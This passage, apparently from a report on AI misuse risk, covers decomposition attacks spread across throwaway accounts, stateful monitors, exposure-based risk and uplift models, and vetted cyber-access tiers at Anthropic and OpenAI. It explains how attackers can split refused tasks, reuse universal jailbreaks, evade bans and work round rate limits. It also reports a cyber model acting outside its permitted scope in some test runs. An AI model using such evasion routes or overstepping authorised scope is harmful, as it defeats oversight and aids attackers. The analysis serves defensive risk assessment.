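A single record for the whole service would avoid the problem of separate budgets, but it would also combine requests from unrelated people. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that the provider cannot tell from this record which requests belong together. If three accounts each ask for one part of a dangerous task, they may belong to three strangers or to one person. The provider's logs would be identical in both cases, so no rule based on them alone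 could block one and allow the other.

Sun and colleagues assembled 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked outright. Each task required two to six pieces of code that a model would write on request. They added 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They then tested defences that had exact information about which piece each request would supply, an advantage no real provider has.

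When the defence kept a separate record for each account, attackers who used a new account for every request completed every task. When it kept one record for the whole service, they completed none, but it also blocked 22% to 25% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. Among more realistic defences that blocked no more than 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, the best still let attackers complete 97.6% of the main test tasks at the first attempt.

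The 22% block rate applies only to requests for code that also appears in a dangerous task. If these requests made up 1% of a service's legitimate traffic, an invented share, the provider would block about 0.2% of legitimate requests overall, which is less than at the middle threshold in the earlier example. Most of the burden would fall on one group of professionals, as with the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

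Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, got more encouraging results. Their monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and passes a group to a language model when enough suspicion has built up. In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75%, with a similar rate of refusals in harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, catching 85% meant disrupting 4.3% of the harmless ones.

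The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. The harmless traffic in the second study was ordinary coding and web tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately included people asking for the same pieces as the attackers. Grouping accounts works when few honest users want what the attackers want. The monitor's false-positive rates were also well above the limits that Sun and colleagues set. Even a hundred to one is a high concentration of misuse compared with one harmful request in 5,000 on the illustrative service used earlier. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps against distributed misuse but does not solve it.

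Sun and colleagues found one case that favours the provider, in which honest users return regularly with accounts it recognises while attackers arrive with new ones. The provider can then block a newcomer's first request for an essential piece. In their calculations, this stopped every attack that had only one attempt per piece and blocked 0.8% of harmless requests. The attackers' success rate rose to 37% with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen. A limit on retries would slow that rise only if it applied to each person rather than each account.

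## Risk models built on exposure and effort

The basic formula multiplies exposure, the number of occasions on which harm could occur, by the chance of harm on each occasion. Insurers and engineers have long treated exposure as a separate quantity. Researchers have recently built more detailed models of AI misuse on the same principle, including one that measures a safeguard by how much time it adds for someone who wants to cause harm.

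### Exposure in insurance, aviation and car safety

Car insurers usually measure exposure in car-years. One car insured for a year counts as one car-year, and so do two cars insured for six months each. Then

**claim frequency = number of claims / exposure**

If an insurer receives 500 claims over 10,000 car-years, the claim frequency is 0.05 per car-year. If the average claim costs $4,000, the insurer expects to pay $200 per car-year. If it lost half its customers, it would expect to pay half as much in total but still $200 per car-year, so it could not halve its premiums.

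The choice of unit matters too. Counting car-years gives the same weight to a car driven all day and one that mostly sits in a garage, which is why some insurers charge by the mile. Counting an AI service's users has the same weakness, because a person who sends one request counts as much as a person who sends ten thousand.

Aviation regulators set failure limits per unit of exposure. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). At exactly that rate, a fleet flying 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years, and a fleet flying a billion hours a year would average one every year. The limit is the same for both fleets, so a manufacturer cannot qualify for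 a looser one by promising to sell only a few aircraft.

The international car-safety standard, ISO 26262, allows a lower safety level for a part when exposure is rarer. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure people (up to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (up to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (up to C3). Together, the ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest.

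Suppose a fault could make a car's steering turn by itself at motorway speed. Someone would probably die (S3), few drivers could correct the steering in time (C3), and cars spend more than 10% of their driving time on motorways (E4). The steering system must therefore meet level D. If a similar fault were dangerous only on icy roads, which make up less than 1% of driving time, the exposure rating would fall to E2 and the required level to B.

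Exposure in this sense describes the average car that has the part. The standard does not allow engineers to lower the rating on the grounds that few cars will have the part. Capping the number of users is like selling fewer cars, whereas vetting users to lower the share of harmful requests is closer to reducing exposure in the standard's sense.

Cyber-risk models add up exposure across many weaknesses. For example, in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) estimate how many times a day attackers can be expected to exploit each software vulnerability, then sum these "hazard rates" across an organisation. This sum is valid if the vulnerabilities are independent.

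### User numbers in AI rules

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model belongs in this category. Most concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and capabilities, but two concern exposure, namely the number of registered end-users and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

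These criteria can bring a widely used model into the category, but a powerful model can also qualify with few users. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs there.

A user count measures reach but is a poor guide to how much misuse to expect. For that, the Act's Code of Practice asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what they are. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify most of the ways a component might fail and estimate how likely each is. There is no comparable list for a general-purpose AI system, because people can use it for almost anything.

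### Actors, attempts, success and damage

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an older cybersecurity method, divides risk into how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much each loss costs. Jackson and colleagues caution that FAIR and similar frameworks suit human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable, not AI systems that improve quickly.

The research organisation SaferAI has applied the same approach to AI misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one,

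**expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success**

Separating actors from attempts lets a model account for two possible effects of AI. AI may tempt more people to attack, and it may help each of them attack more often.

One of the nine scenarios concerns gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI. They began with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger operators, and assumed that about 200 were groups of roughly ten people with enough skill. They narrowed these to the 40% that target companies of the right size, then to the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then to the 29% of those that get in by exploiting software vulnerabilities. That left about 10 groups. Each makes an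 estimated 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000.

If 5% of those attempts succeeded and each success did $500,000 of damage (both figures are invented), the gangs would do $50 million of damage a year. The real inputs are very uncertain. The researchers estimate that there are 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group.

The researchers calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step an attacker has to complete, such as getting into the network, gaining wider access and extracting the data. Small improvements therefore compound. In an illustrative attack with eight steps, raising the chance of completing each step from 80% to 90% raises the chance of overall success from 17% to 43%.

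Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in the ransomware scenario by judging how each factor would change if the gangs had a model able to solve particular test problems. Language models playing the part of experts estimated the effect in the other eight scenarios. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

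The number of attempts per actor was not the main reason for the change in risk from current AI in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that gangs making more attempts would be more likely to attract the police and would run short of infrastructure. An attempt here is an attack on a company, which could involve thousands of chatbot requests or none, so this result does not imply that rate limits matter little.

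The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could account for safeguards by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets this access. That factor should apply only to the damage AI adds, because attackers who cannot use the model can still attack without it. Suppose the damage is $50 million a year without AI and $120 million if every attacker has full access. If a fifth of attackers get access, the expected damage is $50 million plus a fifth of the extra $70 million, or $64 million. Multiplying the whole $120 million by a fifth would give $24 million, which is too low because it also reduces the damage that attackers would cause without AI.

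### The uplift model

The model of Clymer and colleagues, whose structure resembles the basic formula, makes the chance of success depend on how long a person keeps working. Its subject is the novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Uplift means the increase in risk caused by deploying the assistant. The calculation needs these inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts a year
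- *D*, the expected damage from each successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that people will invest in an attempt
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time *t*

The last of these has three versions. *p*ₙₒₙₑ is the chance of success with no AI assistant, *p*ₚᵣₑ the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards, and *p*ₚₒₛₜ the chance with a guarded assistant. Specialists in the type of harm estimate the first version, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the second. In each case,

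**risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t***

The integral is the chance of success averaged over everyone who makes an attempt, allowing for some people giving up sooner than others. The uplift is then

**uplift = risk with the guarded assistant − risk with no assistant**

The paper's equation (2), for the risk with no assistant, appears to contain a misprint. It uses *p*ₚᵣₑ, the curve for the unguarded assistant, where it should use *p*ₙₒₙₑ under the paper's definitions. Using the equation as printed would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one. Since safeguards slow people down, the calculated uplift would be negative, and every guarded assistant would appear to reduce risk.

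The remaining curve, *p*ₚₒₛₜ, comes from testing the safeguards. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests that a person makes per unit of time with an unguarded assistant, so that *r* requests take a time of *r*/*Q*. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time needed to get those *r* requests past the safeguards. Then

***p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)**

In this model, a person with the guarded assistant takes longer to reach the same chance of success as a person with the unguarded one, and safeguards reduce risk because some people give up before reaching it.

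To measure *E*(*r*), the developer gives a red team requests that represent the stages of a harmful project. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with an unguarded answer. The developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion for each tester, then combines and extrapolates the curves. Testers are allowed to start with the easiest requests, while someone with a real project would often need particular answers in a particular order. This should make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

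The UK's AI Security Institute helped develop the method. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous, or that society can prepare for the misuse, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

### A worked example

Suppose there are five attempts a year, each success does $1 billion of damage, and 70% of people will spend two months on an attempt, 20% four months and 10% eight months. The safeguards double the time everything takes. All these figures are invented.

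| Illustrative time spent | Share of people who stop then | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, unguarded assistant | Chance of success, guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 months | 70% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 20% | 0.5% | 10% | 4% |
| 8 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

Because the safeguards double the time needed, the chance of success after two months with the guarded assistant equals the chance after one month with the unguarded assistant, and the same pattern holds down the column.

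With no assistant, the average chance of success is 70% of 0.1%, plus 20% of 0.5%, plus 10% of 2%, or 0.37%. Multiplying this by five attempts and $1 billion gives $18.5 million of expected damage a year. The unguarded assistant raises the average chance to 6.8% and the expected damage to $340 million. Safeguards lower these to 2.5% and $125 million. The uplift from the guarded assistant is $106.5 million a year, about a third of the $321.5 million from the unguarded one. The misprinted equation would have given minus $215 million.

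The few people who persist for eight months make only a tenth of the attempts, but they account for 29% of the expected damage without safeguards and 40% with them. Their share rises because safeguards that slow people down work best against those who give up easily.

The result also depends on whether evading the safeguards takes extra time on every request, as in the example, or only once. A universal jailbreak takes time to find but then works for everything. The testers who broke Anthropic's last-generation classifiers took an average of 27 hours, or less than four working days, to find each universal jailbreak. If a person in the example had to spend that time only once, the safeguards would delay the project by about a tenth of a month and reduce the expected damage by only about 5%, assuming that the chance of success rises linearly between the values in the table. The hours needed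 to find a jailbreak are therefore of little use for estimating risk unless we also know how long it keeps working.

The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks, so a person whose jailbreak stops working each day has to repeat the effort of evading the safeguards. In tests, however, someone who found a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in the set within minutes, before any daily update. The developer also updates the safeguards whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests, the most that its experts think a novice could benefit from in a day.

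### Adding the cost of bans

The tests measure bans separately. If the developer kept closing their accounts, testers would spend much of their time opening new ones instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. In the main evaluation, the system therefore notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they can keep working but still have a reason to avoid bans.

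A second red team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Specialists adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot try, such as using stolen documents. The developer needs to do this only once for each set of identity checks.

The ban formula given earlier expresses the same cost in money. When 1% of attempts got through and a fifth of failures led to a ban, a person lost an average of 19.8 accounts for each useful answer. If opening a new account takes ten minutes, those bans add 3.3 hours to *E*(*r*) for each useful answer. If an identity check raises the time to five hours, they add 99 hours.

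### Where a rate limit enters

The published equations contain no rate limit, but *Q*, the pace of useful requests, is the natural place for one. If a limit allows a person only *L* useful requests per unit of time, and *L* is lower than *Q*, the equation becomes

***p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*L* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)**

Clymer and colleagues assume that people aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. Their developer puts that number at three, so a limit would have to hold people below three useful requests a day to have any effect. That is fewer than the average ChatGPT user sends.

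In the worked example, the pace without safeguards is three useful requests a day, so each takes a third of a day. Evading the safeguards adds another third of a day per request. If a rate limit allows only one useful request a day, each takes a day plus a third of a day for evasion, four times as long as without safeguards. The average chance of success then falls to 0.74%, and the uplift falls from $106.5 million to $18.5 million.

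This assumes that people cannot work on getting past the safeguards while they wait for the next day's allowance. If they can, each request takes only a day, so a project takes three times as long as it would with the unguarded assistant, rather than four times as long.

However, a real limit also counts the requests that the filter blocks. If one harmful request in 50 gets through, a limit of 50 requests a day allows one useful request a day. If the provider then removes its safeguards because the limit seems to be working, all 50 get through. The person wants only three, so the limit has no effect, and the uplift rises from $18.5 million to $321.5 million. Without safeguards, the provider would have to lower the limit to three requests every four days to keep the uplift at $18.5 million.

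Extra accounts weaken the limit in the same way. A person with three accounts can again make three useful requests a day, and the uplift returns to $106.5 million although the safeguards are still in place.

A cap on the number of users doesn't change the number of attempts, *a*, which is the same in the model with and without the assistant. People excluded by the cap still make their attempts, but without the assistant's help. If the cap excludes nine in ten of the people who make attempts, the uplift falls from $106.5 million to about $10.7 million, but the $18.5 million of damage that would have happened anyway remains. If the most determined people get around the cap, the uplift falls by less.

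### A universal jailbreak during deployment

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The hypothetical developer tests its safeguards before and after release, and commits to responding within one month of finding that the risk is on course to exceed its threshold. It offers rewards for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if they cost no more than a novice might pay. If it cannot repair the safeguards in time, it can restrict access to the assistant, so a usage cap serves as an emergency measure.

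The simulation starts attempts at random times and introduces the jailbreak at a chosen moment. From then on, the assistant behaves as though it had no safeguards. People partway through a project keep their progress. In the worked example, someone who had spent two months using the assistant with safeguards would have a 1% chance of success. With the jailbreak, they would reach 4% after one more month instead of two more.

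Averaged over many runs with example parameters, risk rose quickly once the jailbreak appeared and then settled at a higher level. It took three months to pass the threshold, because large-scale projects take a long time even with an unguarded assistant, so a one-month response was fast enough. The three months are not an estimate for any real system, and the researchers call the one-month response time arbitrary. A one-month response would be too slow for a jailbreak that let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

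The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month begins when the developer notices the growing risk. If the developer took two months to notice, it would have no time to spare. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly could cause such a delay, although the risk would also grow more slowly while only one person had it.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. A published jailbreak might encourage many people to start at once, in which case the risk would reach the threshold sooner.

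### The assumptions that matter most

The same difficulty affects the uplift model as a whole, which assumes a fixed number of attempts spread evenly over the year. The SaferAI model, by contrast, allows for AI changing the number of attackers. If the guarded assistant in the worked example led to five additional attempts a year, all $125 million of their expected damage would count as uplift, because none of those attempts would have happened without it. The total would rise from $106.5 million to $231.5 million.

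The uplift model also treats attempts as independent. As with the basic formula, correlation between outcomes does not by itself change the expected damage. But when someone shares a jailbreak, everyone else needs less effort to evade the filters, which raises the expected damage.

Another assumption is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An assistant might also help people choose more damaging targets, which would raise *D*. People can often spend money instead of time. A novice with a few thousand dollars could buy accounts or pay someone else for a jailbreak, so the hours that testers measure may overstate the obstacle.

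The model also assumes that people make the same requests in the same order, however long each one takes. Real people would look for easier requests or stop using the assistant. If safeguards made everything take 16 times as long in the worked example, the equation would give a person who spent eight months a 0.2% chance of success, but that person would have a 2% chance without the assistant. A developer should therefore use whichever chance is higher. Otherwise, the developer would credit strong safeguards with preventing harm that people could have caused without AI.

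Clymer and colleagues describe their equations as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They believe a developer can make every assumption conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. However, too much caution would burden developers with repeated false alarms.

They also warn that this kind of argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. In their model, an attempt takes two weeks or more, which gives the safeguards many requests to obstruct and the developer time to respond. A fraudster who wants one convincing letter needs only one useful answer, so a limit of one useful request a day would not delay the letter. Even if getting past the filter took three hours, the fraudster could finish the same afternoon, long before a one-month response or even a daily update.

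## Limited and vetted access in practice

A waiting list limits only how many people can use a model. Vetted access, which a provider grants after checking someone's identity and purpose, also changes what kind of people can use it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity work and lifted some of their models' blocks for approved users.

### How many people, and which people

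In the basic formula, a cap lowers the number of users, and vetting lowers the share who misuse the service. In the earlier example, cutting a million users to 10,000 left 10 misusers instead of 1,000, assuming the people admitted were typical.

A cap on its own will rarely do better than that, and it may do worse. Places on a waiting list go to people who apply early and keep trying, and someone who plans to make money from fraud may be keener than someone who is merely curious. If misusers were five times as likely as others to get a place, the 10,000 would include about 50 of them, and the cap would reduce their number only 20-fold.

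Vetting filters users and, like an output filter, has a miss rate and a false-positive rate. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people apply, 10 of whom are misusers, and the provider rejects 90% of the misusers and 5% of everyone else. It admits about 9,490 legitimate users and one misuser, so the share of misusers falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

However, the applicants may not resemble ordinary users, because a service with fewer blocks especially appeals to the people the blocks were meant to stop. If 1% of the applicants were misusers, the same check would admit 10 of them alongside about 9,400 legitimate users, and misusers would again make up roughly 0.1% of those admitted. Vetting for a less restricted model therefore has to be stricter than for an ordinary one to produce an equally trustworthy group.

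### OpenAI's early private betas

OpenAI's early restrictions on GPT-3 were mostly numerical limits. The company ran private betas for GPT-3, which opened in June 2020, and for InstructGPT, a series of models trained to follow instructions. It set rate limits, as well as token quotas that capped the total amount of text a customer could process. It also did a simple form of vetting by reviewing what customers planned to do with the models.

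OpenAI kept the scale small partly to discover safety problems among a few users and deal with them before larger launches. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but the hundreds of people and groups it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had much more varied aims, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The company did not say how many customers it had at the time, so the share who misused the model cannot be calculated.

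### Anthropic's programmes

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. ITPro reported that the first partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project began with about 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in June the company added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries.

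Anthropic chose these organisations for what they protect as well as for their trustworthiness. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program for its less dangerous Opus and Sonnet models. The public version of Claude Opus 5 could look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it blocked exploit generation and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). SecurityWeek reported that users in the program got a version with looser restrictions. At that stage, everyone in the program had the same level of access.

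On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged the two programmes and created three tiers. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Approved users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 |
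| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | Testing critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

All three access tiers include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, for which Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The number of organisations may greatly understate how many people have access. If the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations each filled 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access.

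The checks are much more thorough for some tiers than for others. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Two days is enough to verify a passport or a company's registration, but not to investigate a person's background in much detail.

Mythos models follow the same usage rules as Claude Fable, so approved users don't face a lower rate limit. A Max plan subscriber can use up to half of a weekly allowance on the two together and can then buy more. A limit that users can lift by paying does little to restrain misuse. The caps that matter for risk in this programme are those on the number of people in each organisation, which Anthropic enforces strictly. If a developer platform customer exceeds the limit for its tier, all of its workspaces lose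 the special access until the number falls again.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited scheme for partner organisations. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes. Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, although OpenAI first released it to a limited group.

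OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates what each level of access permitted at the time. A user asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines when the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the site.

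In June, OpenAI released a more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, still only to vetted companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August, it reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave most defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red gave approved users its specialised cyber models. Many defenders had been complaining of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

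OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the latest of the specialised models, on 5 November. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Only some Daybreak Red customers received the model at first, and the rest were due to get it over the following weeks.

The next table shows the position at the end of November, based on the access rules published by OpenAI.

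| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except within an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
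| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, the broader tier, but not for Daybreak Red. Blue access lifts blocks only on older or less capable models, so an independent researcher who has it faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone OpenAI has never vetted.

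### How far each tier relaxes the blocks

Anthropic tested its new tiers on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges, with the safeguards set for each type of user in turn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

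- without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt
- with Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded
- with Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as its 34 successes out of 50 under Red Team Access. The filter therefore made no measurable difference, and the 16 failures under Red Team Access were due to the limits of the model's ability.

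The trials measure how far Anthropic has relaxed the filter in each tier. Their results correspond to the miss rate in the basic formula for an approved user who decides to attack someone. If that user had Red Team Access, the filter would miss close to 100% of operations like these. With Defense Access, about 8% would succeed.

The 8% figure is rough. Even if all 50 trials were independent, four successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 19%. Repeated attempts at the same challenge are not fully independent, and all four successes could have come from one challenge. A person who reworded every blocked request might also do better than a model working through fixed challenges.

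The trials do not measure how many approved users would misuse the model. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber abilities with more defenders. The results support that conclusion for Defense Access, where the filter still stopped most of the attacks. For Red Team Access, they show only that legitimate testers can work without interruption. The safety of Red Team Access depends on who is approved and what else restrains them.

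When OpenAI introduced the Daybreak tiers, it published a comparable test of how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

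At that time, Daybreak Blue removed the separate checks that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The completion rate barely rose because the model's own refusals were still in place. But OpenAI's example requests are plainly worded and contain no jailbreak attempts. With Blue access, a jailbreak would have to defeat only the model's refusals, so the 2.0% figure may greatly understate what a misuser could obtain.

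The two companies' figures are not comparable. OpenAI counted answers to individual requests, whereas Anthropic counted completed operations, and a single block or mistake can make an operation fail.

### The controls that replace the filter

When a provider relaxes its filter for approved users, it relies more on other controls. OpenAI lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use, and legal attestations from users that their work is authorised. Under Red Team Access, Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

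**Checks on identity and purpose.** Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name and business registration number. Red Team Access requires evidence of real security work. For example, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report or a client reference.

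These requirements cost far more to fake than a phone verification, which costs $0.26. A criminal group could register a company and wait a year, or bribe someone at a real testing firm, but a single ban could then make a year's preparation useless.

**Account security.** Someone who steals an approved account gets its access without passing any check, and strict vetting makes those accounts more valuable to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore require or are introducing login methods that a fake sign-in page cannot capture. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days, so a thief could use a stolen key for a week at most. From 15 December, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys. By default, OpenAI accepts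 API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from networks it has approved.

A provider that doesn't block a harmful request can still detect it afterwards if it keeps a record. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. This requirement doesn't apply to organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, which weakens the control for them. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include an exemption from data storage.

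Retention carries risks for honest users too, because a security researcher's conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared they would be training a competitor. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company then assured customers they could still opt out of model training. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, said the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

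Both companies allow users to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers. In every tier, it prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

A request rarely shows whether the user has permission. In OpenAI's example from May, the user just names a website, and a criminal could have typed the same sentence. The provider therefore has to rely on the user's word and on monitoring for suspicious targets. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

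The model may also attack the wrong system even when the user means no harm. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber went outside its permitted scope in 5.51% of graded runs when it had no safety instructions. The figure for GPT-6 Cyber was 0.07%. Vetting users would not have prevented these errors.

A provider can let people benefit from a model without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access. In August, the company began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, Claude Security. They receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit.

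This arrangement allows the number of people who benefit to grow much faster than the number who could steer the model towards an attack. Some danger remains because a detailed description of an unfixed flaw also helps an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only their own code.

### The dispute over how many to admit

In April 2026, the two companies publicly disagreed about how widely to share these abilities. Anthropic had about 50 partners, while OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of individuals. Later that month, OpenAI extended the programme to vetted government bodies at every level, from federal to local.

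Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be the only judge of who gets access. She told Gold in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that cyber defence should not be the preserve of "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies". OpenAI called its approach democratised access and wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, to admit legitimate defenders of every size. TechRadar observed that OpenAI seemed to be presenting Mythos's small group of users as a disadvantage, although GPT-5.4-Cyber was not open to everyone either.

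According to Gold, Anthropic believed a slower, more cautious approach was necessary to avoid fuelling an arms race with hackers. It planned to give the defenders of the most important software a head start. According to a launch statement quoted by Nolan (2026), securing the world's infrastructure might take years while AI advanced within months. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

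Admitting more people raises the expected number of misusers, and the increase may be more than proportional. Suppose, hypothetically, that a narrow programme admits 1,000 people from well-known organisations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model. A broad programme admits 20,000 people who are harder to check, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The broad programme has 20 times as many people but 100 times as many expected misusers, 10 instead of 0.1. The chance of at least one misuser rises from about 10% to near certainty.

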